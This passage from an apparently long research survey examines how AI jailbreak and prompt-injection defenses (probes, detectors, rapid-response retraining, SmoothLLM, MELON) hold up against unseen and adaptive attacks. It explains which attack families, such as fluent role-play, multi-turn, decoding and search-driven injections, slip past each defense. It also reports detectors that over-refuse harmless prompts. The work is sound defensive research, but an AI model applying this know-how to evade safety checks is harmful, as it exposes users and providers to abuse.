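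Fomin also held out whole categories, with these results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The pooled AUC fell by a further 2.8 points. Most of the extra loss was on plain harmful requests, where training on AdvBench had evidently helped the detector recognise HarmBench, and vice versa. The small change for jailbreaks is weak evidence that the detector handles new families, because Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in training. For prompt injections, training on the other injection datasets had contributed little, and detection of LLMail attacks improved by 9.9 points when the other two were missing as well. A known family from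 a new source can therefore be about as hard to detect as a new family.

Conversely, a test can use a new attack family from a familiar source. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier probe, was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter design for detectors that monitor AI agents. It holds out each of seven attack families together with the harmless sessions from the same machines, so recognising the machine doesn't help a detector.

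### Detectors facing held-out families

Tehabsim and colleagues trained the probe described above only on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, so its training data included none of the twelve jailbreak families used to test it. These families include persuasion, translation into Zulu, and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. Across four language models, the probe's average AUC was 0.88 to 0.95. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real users' messages, it caught 40% to 71% of the attacks, and at 1% it caught 19% to 42%. The AUC looks better because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many harmless messages for a real service.

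These averages include complete failures. One family, SAA, puts the request into a fixed template and adds a suffix optimised by a program. At the 1% setting, the probe caught no SAA attacks on any of the four models. A crude filter, which measures only how improbable a text is, caught every SAA attack on three models, though it missed most attacks from the twelve families overall.

Google DeepMind's tests for its Gemini models show how much the design of a probe matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and kept two sets of disguised requests out of training. They disguised one set with published jailbreaks and had a language model rewrite each request in the other as part of a story.

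A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 13.7% of undisguised requests, 70.5% of those with published jailbreaks and 47.6% of the stories. The selected design, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, missed 8.6% of undisguised requests, 2.4% of those with published jailbreaks and 42.5% of the stories. It caught published jailbreaks more reliably than undisguised requests, perhaps because many jailbreaks add suspicious text and leave the request readable. Testing only on published jailbreaks would not have revealed this design's weakness against stories. The researchers chose the design after seeing the test results, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

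Some detectors do much better on attack families left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector on four families of attacks meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When trained on three families, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false positives. However, all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool.

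*BASIS* (2026) reports similar success with six simple types of prompt injection. Probes trained on any one type also worked on the other five, usually with a log-loss of 0.15 to 0.27, which means they typically gave the right answer a probability of about 76% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The types are closely related, and one combines others, so they may be closer to variants of one family than to six separate families.

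A detector can still work on text from a new source if the attack stays the same. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector for prompt injections that wait for a trigger, using Enron emails as the surrounding text. On other text collections, including Wikipedia and Hillary Clinton's emails, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.9996. The researchers cut every document to 100 words and inserted the injections themselves. Only the surrounding text was unfamiliar, whereas in Fomin's test the attacks also came from other people.

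### AttentionSwitch, a defense trained on plain requests

The strongest evidence that a defense can handle unfamiliar attack families comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which changes how a model answers instead of detecting attacks. The method adjusts attention heads, the components a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. It learns to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of the heads, depending on the prompt, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It needs only 30 examples: 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with normal answers.

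The tests covered five models and nine types of attack, counting plain harmful requests as one type. When the harmful training examples came from three of the types, the models rejected 96.58% of attacks. When those examples were all plain requests, the models rejected 96.44%. Training only on hand-written jailbreaks gave the highest rejection rate, 98.32%. Training on more types of attack therefore made little difference to the average rejection rate.

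The starting point was already high, since the same models rejected 71.2% of the attacks without any defense. Six of the nine types are also closely related: in each, a program uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it comply. Grouping those six together gives a more informative picture. These are averages over the five models:

| Type of attack | Rejected without defense | Rejected after training on plain requests |
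|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Six kinds of optimised string | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 48.9% | 93.8% |

The improvement is largest for the two attack types written in ordinary language, so the result doesn't depend on the optimised strings. The defended models still gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary requests, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

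AttentionSwitch's results likely differ from Fomin's in part because AttentionSwitch starts with a model that already refuses many harmful requests. Its training examples use the model's own refusals, so the method may mainly extend an existing ability to more situations. A probe, by contrast, has to learn what counts as an attack from its training data.

The tests also differ in what they hold constant. Obidov and colleagues drew all their harmful requests from the same four benchmarks, so even the new types of attack probably used requests from familiar sources. Their nine types include no prompt injections, and none consists of translations, ciphers or long conversations. They also tuned the method's settings with examples from three of the types, which gave the version trained on plain requests a little indirect help.

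None of the nine attack types was adaptive in the main test. In a separate test, the researchers ran PAIR and one of the string-finding programs, GCG, directly against the models trained on plain requests. The models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, down from 94.7% for the same two methods in the main test, so nearly three times as many attacks succeeded. The lowest rejection rate was 71.5%, for DeepSeek-7B against GCG.

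## Can a defense keep up by learning from each new report?

A detector that misses an unfamiliar attack may catch it later if the developer learns of the attack and retrains the detector. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on this instead of trying to build an unbreakable defense. The developer finds a successful attack, has a language model write many similar ones, and trains the detector on them. The proposal was partly a response to the fact that attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of their release.

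### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, conversations that approach a harmful request gradually, and harmful requests nested inside another task, such as completing a computer program. They gave the defense one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised how the example worked and wrote attacks of the same kind for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers used these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts to retrain a detector that screened the inputs to three language models.

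This cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same six strategies. The reduction is relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time. The researchers set the detector's threshold to keep refusals of harmless training prompts at their original level. Refusals of real users' harmless messages rose only slightly, but the training data included messages from the same collection.

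On altered versions of the attacks, the reduction was 93.6%. For example, the altered cipher attack used a different encoding, and the altered nested request asked the model to complete a paragraph instead of a program. Each altered attack was a variant of a strategy that the detector had trained on, although Peng and colleagues call these attacks out-of-distribution. The detector always trained on all six strategies, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a new attack family.

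Much of the benefit came from the generated attacks. Attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the unaltered and altered versions, when the detector was trained on repeated copies of the six original examples. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The language model sometimes wrote poor examples, including some that turned the harmful request into a fairly innocent one. A detector trained to block such examples may learn to block harmless requests too.

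### How a detector ages

Peng and colleagues simulated a single round of learning. Piet and colleagues studied what happens over ten months, using jailbreaks and harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector they trained only on the first month's data went from missing 0.2% of attacks to missing 5.5%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

They then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts as attacks or harmless, and the researchers trained its successor on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, self-training reduced the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining every week on correct human labels also gave 0.3%, so human labels after the first month made no measurable difference.

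Self-training works if the detector already recognises most of the new attacks. Suppose 100 prompts using a new variant arrive in one week and the detector catches 90. Its successor will train on 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and will probably catch more prompts of that variant. But if the prompts belong to a new family and the detector catches only 10, its successor will train on 90 attacks labelled as harmless. It may then label attacks of this kind as harmless with more confidence.

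Self-training did much worse when Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month. The self-trained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so they compared false negative rates at higher ones:

| Detector, starting from one week of human labels | Attacks missed at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.5% |
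| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the 1% setting, self-training was no better than leaving the detector alone, and possibly worse. The researchers ran this experiment only once, so the half-point difference may be noise. Retraining less often also hurt. With self-training every two months, the detector missed 4.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, the same as with no retraining.

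### What the ten months leave out

The low error rates depend partly on how Piet and colleagues built their dataset. Roughly three quarters of the jailbreaks come from 76 popular texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average. Once the detector has learned a text, that text will often appear again. This reasonably imitates people who copy popular jailbreaks from a website, but it makes detection easier than it would be against people who write their own.

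The dates also favour the defender. The researchers dated each of the 76 jailbreaks to the day it had the most net votes and ignored its earlier history. The dataset therefore leaves out the period when only a few people were using a new jailbreak, which is when a real developer would want to catch it.

Piet and colleagues excluded multi-turn jailbreaks, single-purpose jailbreaks and attacks optimised by a program. They assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. But some people whose prompts get blocked will change them until they work. The study's results therefore probably understate how quickly a detector becomes less effective against determined attackers.

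### Recognising attacks by their results

Because self-training can fail on a completely new family of jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, that examines what a prompt achieves instead of how it is worded. It checks a prompt only if an automated moderation tool has flagged the response as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak, each involving a different type of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

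On the main dataset, at a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. So monitoring was clearly worse on familiar attacks.

The order reversed on attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two attack-writing programs absent from the dataset. Among attacks that drew harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring used the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the main dataset, but Piet and colleagues give no false positive rate for the detector in this comparison. If these attacks had arrived in ordinary traffic, the detector would have labelled nearly nine in ten as harmless, and its successor would have been trained on those labels.

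Active monitoring can't find a jailbreak until the model has given a harmful answer and the moderation tool has detected it. It also looks for jailbreaks that work with many requests, so it tends to miss those written for a single purpose. A developer who trained only on what it found would have a sample dominated by universal jailbreaks, much like the one that narrow bug bounties produce. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to bring possible new threats to human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data.

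Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for a new attack method by examining a series of prompts together. Their monitor compares each prompt with every known source, meaning a known attack method used against a particular language model. For each source it calculates p, which is roughly the share of that source's known prompts that are at least as unusual as the new one. It then calculates

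evidence of a new source = smallest value, over known sources, of (average of −ln p over the last 10 prompts)

Suppose the developer knows of role-play and cipher attacks, and ten role-play prompts arrive, each with p = 0.5 for role-play and p = 0.01 for ciphers. The average of −ln p is 0.7 for role-play and 4.6 for ciphers. The smaller average is low, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. If ten prompts of an unknown kind arrive instead, each with p = 0.02 for role-play and p = 0.01 for ciphers, the smaller average is 3.9, because the prompts are unlikely under both known sources. The monitor raises an alarm if the smaller average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

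Qian and colleagues left out each of eleven attack methods in turn, then tested the monitor on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the missing method halfway through. The monitor detected 46% of these switches, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known source. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, though a detector trained on the known method would presumably catch some of them anyway.

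The streams consisted entirely of attacks. A real service would first have to separate attacks from millions of harmless messages, and the attacks its detector misses may be the ones from a new family. The absence of false alarms also doesn't show how often the monitor would react to a new but harmless use of the service.

### Does each lesson help with the next attack?

Rapid response would be more useful if training on one attack family also gave some protection against the next. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by keeping some attack families, separated by mechanism, out of a detector's training. As the pool of attack strategies used in training grew from 50 to 200, the share of held-out attacks the detector missed fell from 54% to 26%. When the pool stayed at 50, continued training lowered that share only to 49%. Adding new attack strategies therefore helped much more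 than training longer on the original ones.

The fully trained detector flagged almost none of the ordinary questions in six standard collections. It flagged 2.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, and 20% in a second test of this kind. The 26% comes from held-out attacks that Qi and colleagues wrote once and didn't adapt to the detector. They started from a ready-made detector, whose earlier training may have included some of these attack families.

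A commercial product shows a similar but weaker effect. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 and has since retrained repeatedly. They followed six threats that had got past it. Three were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and disguising requests in mathematical symbols. The other three were harmful subjects that had been missing from the detector's training data.

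They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 100% means no missed attacks and no false alarms. The table lists the threats in the order Sangfor trained on them. For the first threat, there were no earlier rounds to learn from.

| Threat | Original detector | After rounds on earlier threats only | After its own round |
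|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | – | 96.7% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

For the last five threats, training on earlier threats raised F1 by about 7 points on average, while training on the threat itself raised it by 36. Even after five rounds of updates, the detector handled mathematical disguises poorly until Sangfor trained it on them directly. The detector also kept its performance on earlier threats, with an F1 of 96.2% on classical Chinese after all six rounds, because Sangfor retrains it on all the accumulated examples each time.

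Sangfor's detector had trained on only two new jailbreak techniques before it encountered the mathematical one, whereas the DARWIN detector trained on up to 200 strategies. This may explain the weaker carry-over. The two measures also differ, so the sizes of the improvements aren't directly comparable.

### From report to fix

Sangfor's update process is close to what Peng and colleagues proposed. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models take about five hours to write 4,000 training prompts and another three to check and select them, and training takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the detector needs an extra round of correction. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four a month. From April to June 2026, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

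It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's staff took over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so they produced poor training data. Rapid response is limited by what these models can imitate. Sangfor's process also handles only single requests and single exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

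Few response times have been published for other companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a jailbreak of Fable 5 for which the company announced a new classifier 18 days after the US government's export order. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Sangfor measures its times from when staff confirm a threat, which may be long after the first attack. For new jailbreak techniques, the company relies on feedback from clients, its own testers, recent research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of them unreliable. The figure of 14 out of 15 therefore covers only threats that somebody noticed and leaves out any technique its users kept secret.

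Noticing an attack sooner can matter more than fixing it sooner. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 100 times a day and the developer takes 20 days to find out. If the fix takes another three days, people can use the jailbreak 2,300 times before it stops working. A one-day fix would reduce that to 2,100, only 9% fewer. If the developer found out after five days and still took three to fix it, the total would be 800.

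### The cost of a hasty fix

A developer in a hurry can block an attack by flagging everything that looks like it, including many harmless prompts. Sangfor's original detector caught 97.4% of role-play attacks but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless prompts. Ming and colleagues generate about as many harmless examples as harmful ones, and for a new technique they put the harmless ones in the same disguise. The detector then has to learn to tell them apart by what the user wants, because both kinds share the same style.

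Someone has to check that these examples are correctly labelled, which takes time. A broad filter can also stay broad for a while. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August, about two months after the model's first release. The update cut the number of times the system switched to a less capable model after a biology question by about 85%. Before then, everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, had often triggered the safeguards.

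Checking also protects against deliberate sabotage. If every report went straight into training, an attacker could submit harmless prompts labelled as attacks, or attacks labelled as harmless. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly for this reason.

### When a later fix is too late

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if the check is too slow or expensive to run before the user sees the answer. This is plausible for an answer that openly describes how to commit a crime. A jailbreak is harder to recognise if the answer is in code or the user has split the request into parts that each look innocent. Automated graders also make many mistakes on ordinary text. With an error rate like the MLCommons grader's, a developer would have far too many false reports to investigate.

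They also say that monitoring is most likely to help if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Selective reporting puts this assumption in doubt. If researchers and hobbyists mainly report role-play while criminals use something else, a developer could fix every reported attack within a day and still do little to stop the criminals.

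Even a fast and accurate response helps only with harm that takes time. Someone who uses a jailbreak to write scam messages needs it to keep working for weeks, so a fix after one day prevents most of the damage. Someone who needs a single set of instructions for a weapon can save the answer, and retraining the detector the next day won't stop them from using it.

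## How much does the score change when the attacks change?

Testers usually judge whether a defense can stop a new attack by its score on known ones, and that score can depend heavily on which attacks they picked. Swapping one published jailbreak for another can move the same model's attack success rate from 0% to 82%. Defenses with attack success rates near zero on a fixed list have also failed almost completely against people who set out to break them. But those people knew more and tried harder, so selection bias accounts for only part of the difference.

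### Thirty attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper and write working code for the attack, usually in under half an hour. They reproduced 30 attacks this way, then ran all of them on ten models, using the same source of harmful requests and the same automated grader.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13%. Fifteen of the 30 attacks never worked on it. But Mousetrap, which makes the model decode a disguised request step by step, succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS, which presents the request as part of a crime report, succeeded 51.1% of the time. The model's average would have been 0% on a benchmark with only the fifteen failed attacks and about 18% on one with only the other fifteen.

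If a benchmark has n attacks with an average success rate of m, and someone removes k attacks whose own average is f, then

new average = (n × m − k × f) ÷ (n − k)

Without Mousetrap, GPT-OSS-120B's average falls to (30 × 9.13 − 82) ÷ 29 = 6.6%. Removing a whole family can help one model and hurt another. Three of the 30 attacks use what Fang and colleagues call formal wrappers, which put the request into a structured format such as code:

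| Attacks included | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 29.5% | 9.1% |
| Formal wrappers only | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| All except formal wrappers | 25.5% | 9.9% |

A tester who didn't know about formal wrappers would report a 25.5% attack success rate for GPT-5.1, only four points below the rate for the full set of attacks. The average changes little because few of the attacks are formal wrappers, but an attacker who used them would succeed about two times in three.

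The average for a family of attacks can mislead in the same way. Eleven of the attacks disguise the request and have the model reconstruct it, and their average success rate on GPT-5.1 is 26.0%. Two of the eleven are versions of one attack, JailCon, and they succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. The other nine average about 11%.

Attacks also become less effective against newer models. TAP, published in 2023, succeeded 86% of the time when Fang and colleagues reproduced it on GPT-4o, but never on GPT-5.1. A list of attacks from 2023 could therefore make GPT-5.1 look much safer than a list from 2025 would. The 30 attacks are also a selected sample, because the researchers considered only text attacks that don't need full access to the model's internals, and only from papers with results on one of two standard benchmarks.

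### Defenses made for one kind of attack

Many defenses rely on a trait their designers expected attacks to have. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six such defenses on six open-weight models. The designers had mostly used program-generated attacks, such as the near-gibberish strings that GCG produces. Pratap and colleagues used 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They didn't adapt the prompts to any defense, so the results mainly reflect a change of attack family.

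A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. In the original study, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, which was roughly the best threshold for catching them. In the audit, the filter's perplexity test flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, and 346 of the prompts it passed were successful jailbreaks. Fluent attacks can pass the test because a language model doesn't find fluent text improbable, as the filter's designers had warned.

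SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. A GCG string stops working after a few such changes, and the SmoothLLM paper reported success rates below 1%. But a role-play story still makes sense with some typos. In the audit, attacks succeeded an average of 13.3% of the time across the six models without a defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks whether what remains looks harmful. With this defense, the average was 13.2% whether it deleted 10% or half of the prompt, because these jailbreaks have no separate harmful ending to remove.

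Differences of a few points in either direction in this audit are probably noise. One model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so nearly all the information comes from the other two. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the audit made 30 such comparisons. The evidence that these defenses don't help much against fluent jailbreaks is stronger than the evidence that they raise attack success rates.

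Spreading a request over several turns changed the results far more. DeepSeek-r1 refused every single-message jailbreak but complied in 75.7% of four-turn conversations, even with a monitor checking them. Across all six models, the monitor flagged only 12% of successful attacks, whereas its designers had reported a 93% defense success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to choose the monitor's decision rule themselves, so their choice may explain some of the gap.

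In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks against 16 defenses in an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. GCG never succeeded against the agent with no defense, so a test that used only GCG could not have shown any benefit. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, succeeded 76% of the time. Leaving it out would reverse the order of two defenses:

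| Defense | AutoDAN | Average of the other eight attacks | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| RPO | 64% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 20% | 4.8% | 6.4% |

RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, while Self-Reminder adds a plain reminder to behave responsibly. RPO is clearly weak against AutoDAN, but the gap between the two defenses against the other eight attacks is too small to be reliable. RPO's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous was 57%, compared with 22% for Self-Reminder and 8% with no defense. One detector, Prompt Guard, let no attack through, but it also refused every harmless prompt, so its 0% is not evidence that it can recognise attacks.

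Attacks on agents can also cause damage that the score doesn't measure. When Mia and colleagues tested TRACE, an attack on an agent's planning, the share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%. The share of harmful final answers stayed about the same, at 11.5% with the attack and 13.5% without it. Someone who graded only final answers would conclude that TRACE doesn't work.

### Attacks developed against the defense

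Neither comparison redesigned its attacks for a particular defense. Nasr and colleagues did so in October 2025 for 12 published defenses. Their method was a loop: propose some attacks, score the defended system's response, keep the promising ones and revise them. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
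- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, rewarding it when its attempts get closer to success.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, using feedback on why they failed.
- Human red-teaming relied on more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers picked the methods most likely to work on each defense instead of running all four on all twelve. For prompt injection, they mainly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. The table compares one fixed attack template from AgentDojo with their evolutionary search. The median is the number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases where 800 attempts weren't enough. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

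| Defense | How it works | Fixed template | Search | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
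| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 2% originally, 5% when rerun | 96% | 37 |

Combining defenses didn't help much. With Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, the fixed template succeeded 1% of the time, but search still succeeded 99% of the time.

PIGuard is a partial exception, at 71% with Gemini and between 49% and 64% with the three other models. But Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defense and only 39% with PIGuard, so the detector may stop attacks partly by blocking a lot of input, whether or not it is malicious. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

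Defenses against jailbreaks did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel is a prompt injection detector whose designers had reported almost no missed attacks. The attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

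The people in the competition broke every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The success rate per submission was much lower, between 0% and 44% depending on the model and defense. A developer could therefore cite either 100% or at most 44% from the same competition. Extra prizes for the shortest successful prompts may also have discouraged long attacks.

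### Training against a live attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested both MetaSecAlign, which was trained on example attacks, and the Llama model it started from, so their results show the effect of that training. Training reduced the fixed template's success rate by six-sevenths, from 35% to 5%, but reduced the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of attempts the search needed from 14 to 37.

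Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against a fixed set of attacks, or against weak ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore 1,000 stored prompt injections. The model can learn what those injections have in common, and the training doesn't test whether a reworded one still works. The alternative is to generate new attacks during training, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. After each update, an attacker searches for an injection that succeeds against the updated model, and the developer trains on it next.

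They say only this second approach has produced meaningful robustness, and only for the kinds of attack that the training attacker can generate. Image classifiers have the same limit, since training them against small colour changes does little to protect them against warping. An attacker program replaces the developer's list of reported attacks with the attacks it can find, so one that writes only single English messages won't prepare a model for ciphers or long conversations, however long it runs.

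Google DeepMind (2025) took an approach between these two. It used automated red teaming to generate effective prompt injections for Gemini, then fine-tuned the model on a large dataset of them. These attacks are better matched to Gemini than a public list would be, but the dataset is still fixed unless Google keeps generating new attacks as the model changes.

### How much of the rise is selection bias?

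The jump from 2% to 96% does not isolate the error that unreported attacks cause, because the new attacks differed from the old ones in at least three ways. The defense had less exposure to them, the attackers could use what they knew about the defense, and they could keep trying until something worked.

Results from the undefended Gemini model help separate these causes. Search raised its attack success rate from 30% to 100%, even though it had no added defense for an attacker to know about. With GPT-5 Mini, the rate rose from 0% to 75%. Repeated attempts and new wording were enough to produce these increases.

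Results against the MELON defense give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON reruns the agent with a request to summarise what the tools returned, in place of the user's request, and treats a repeat of the same action as a sign of injection. With Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded 23% of the time. Search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model wasn't told about the defense, and 95% when it had a full description. So about 53 points came from search and new wording, and 19 from knowing how MELON works. The split isn't exact, because an attacker who watches a defended system respond also learns something about the defense.

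Unreported attack families probably contributed little. The search program tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. They only reviewed the results informally, but a program that relies on a language model would be expected to reuse known strategies, because most of the model's information about attacks comes from published text. Most of the program's successes were therefore probably new variants of reported families. The fixed test missed them because it contained a single template, so the selection happened when someone built the test, long after those families had been reported.

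The experiment is strong evidence that static tests overstate robustness, but it can't show how these defenses would handle a family of attacks that nobody has reported. The adaptive attacks' success rates might understate the danger from such a family, since the search mostly reused known ideas. The rates can also be too high. In one case the attacker program raised its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited the scoring method without beating the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

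### How much effort is realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. One could object that most attackers lack the skill and patience for such attacks, and the researchers accept that detectors can block unsophisticated ones.

Many of the attacks needed few attempts, which weakens the objection. Against the defenses in the table, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 attempts. The median was 110 for the hardest combination, MELON with GPT-5 Mini. By comparison, a standard run of GCG makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 queries. One capable person can also find an attack and post it for others to copy.

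But attacks are easier in the laboratory than in the real world. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. A user who sends 40 suspicious prompts in a row may also lose their account. OpenAI, for example, looks for abuse after the fact and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These obstacles matter less for a detector that anyone can download, since an attacker can practise on a private copy. They also matter less for prompt injection if the attacker can rehearse on their own account and plant only the finished attack.

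Recent models still resist fixed attacks better than adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks and blocked almost all of those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the successful attacks revised the prompt after each failure. A benchmark that used only fixed disguises would have missed nearly all of the successes.

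### The attacks behind published figures

Developers publish many of their robustness figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The attacks used to produce these figures range from old public lists to programs that adapt to the model.

The tests in OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 are mostly static. The card reports robustness to "known prompt injection attacks". For jailbreaks, it uses the public benchmark StrongReject, after removing the examples that all of OpenAI's models, including the much older GPT-4o, had handled safely. Removing them makes sense because examples that every model passes can't show progress. But the resulting score can't be compared with other StrongReject results, and every remaining attack had worked on at least one OpenAI model.

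OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update to the card. GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed by a user, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the largest version. For instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages, the rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, which usually means that an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. If GPT-5.6 also trained against GPT-Red, the 0.05% measures its resistance to an attacker it had already faced in training.

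OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. If the set includes jailbreaks that OpenAI collected by breaking Sol, the comparison favours Astra.

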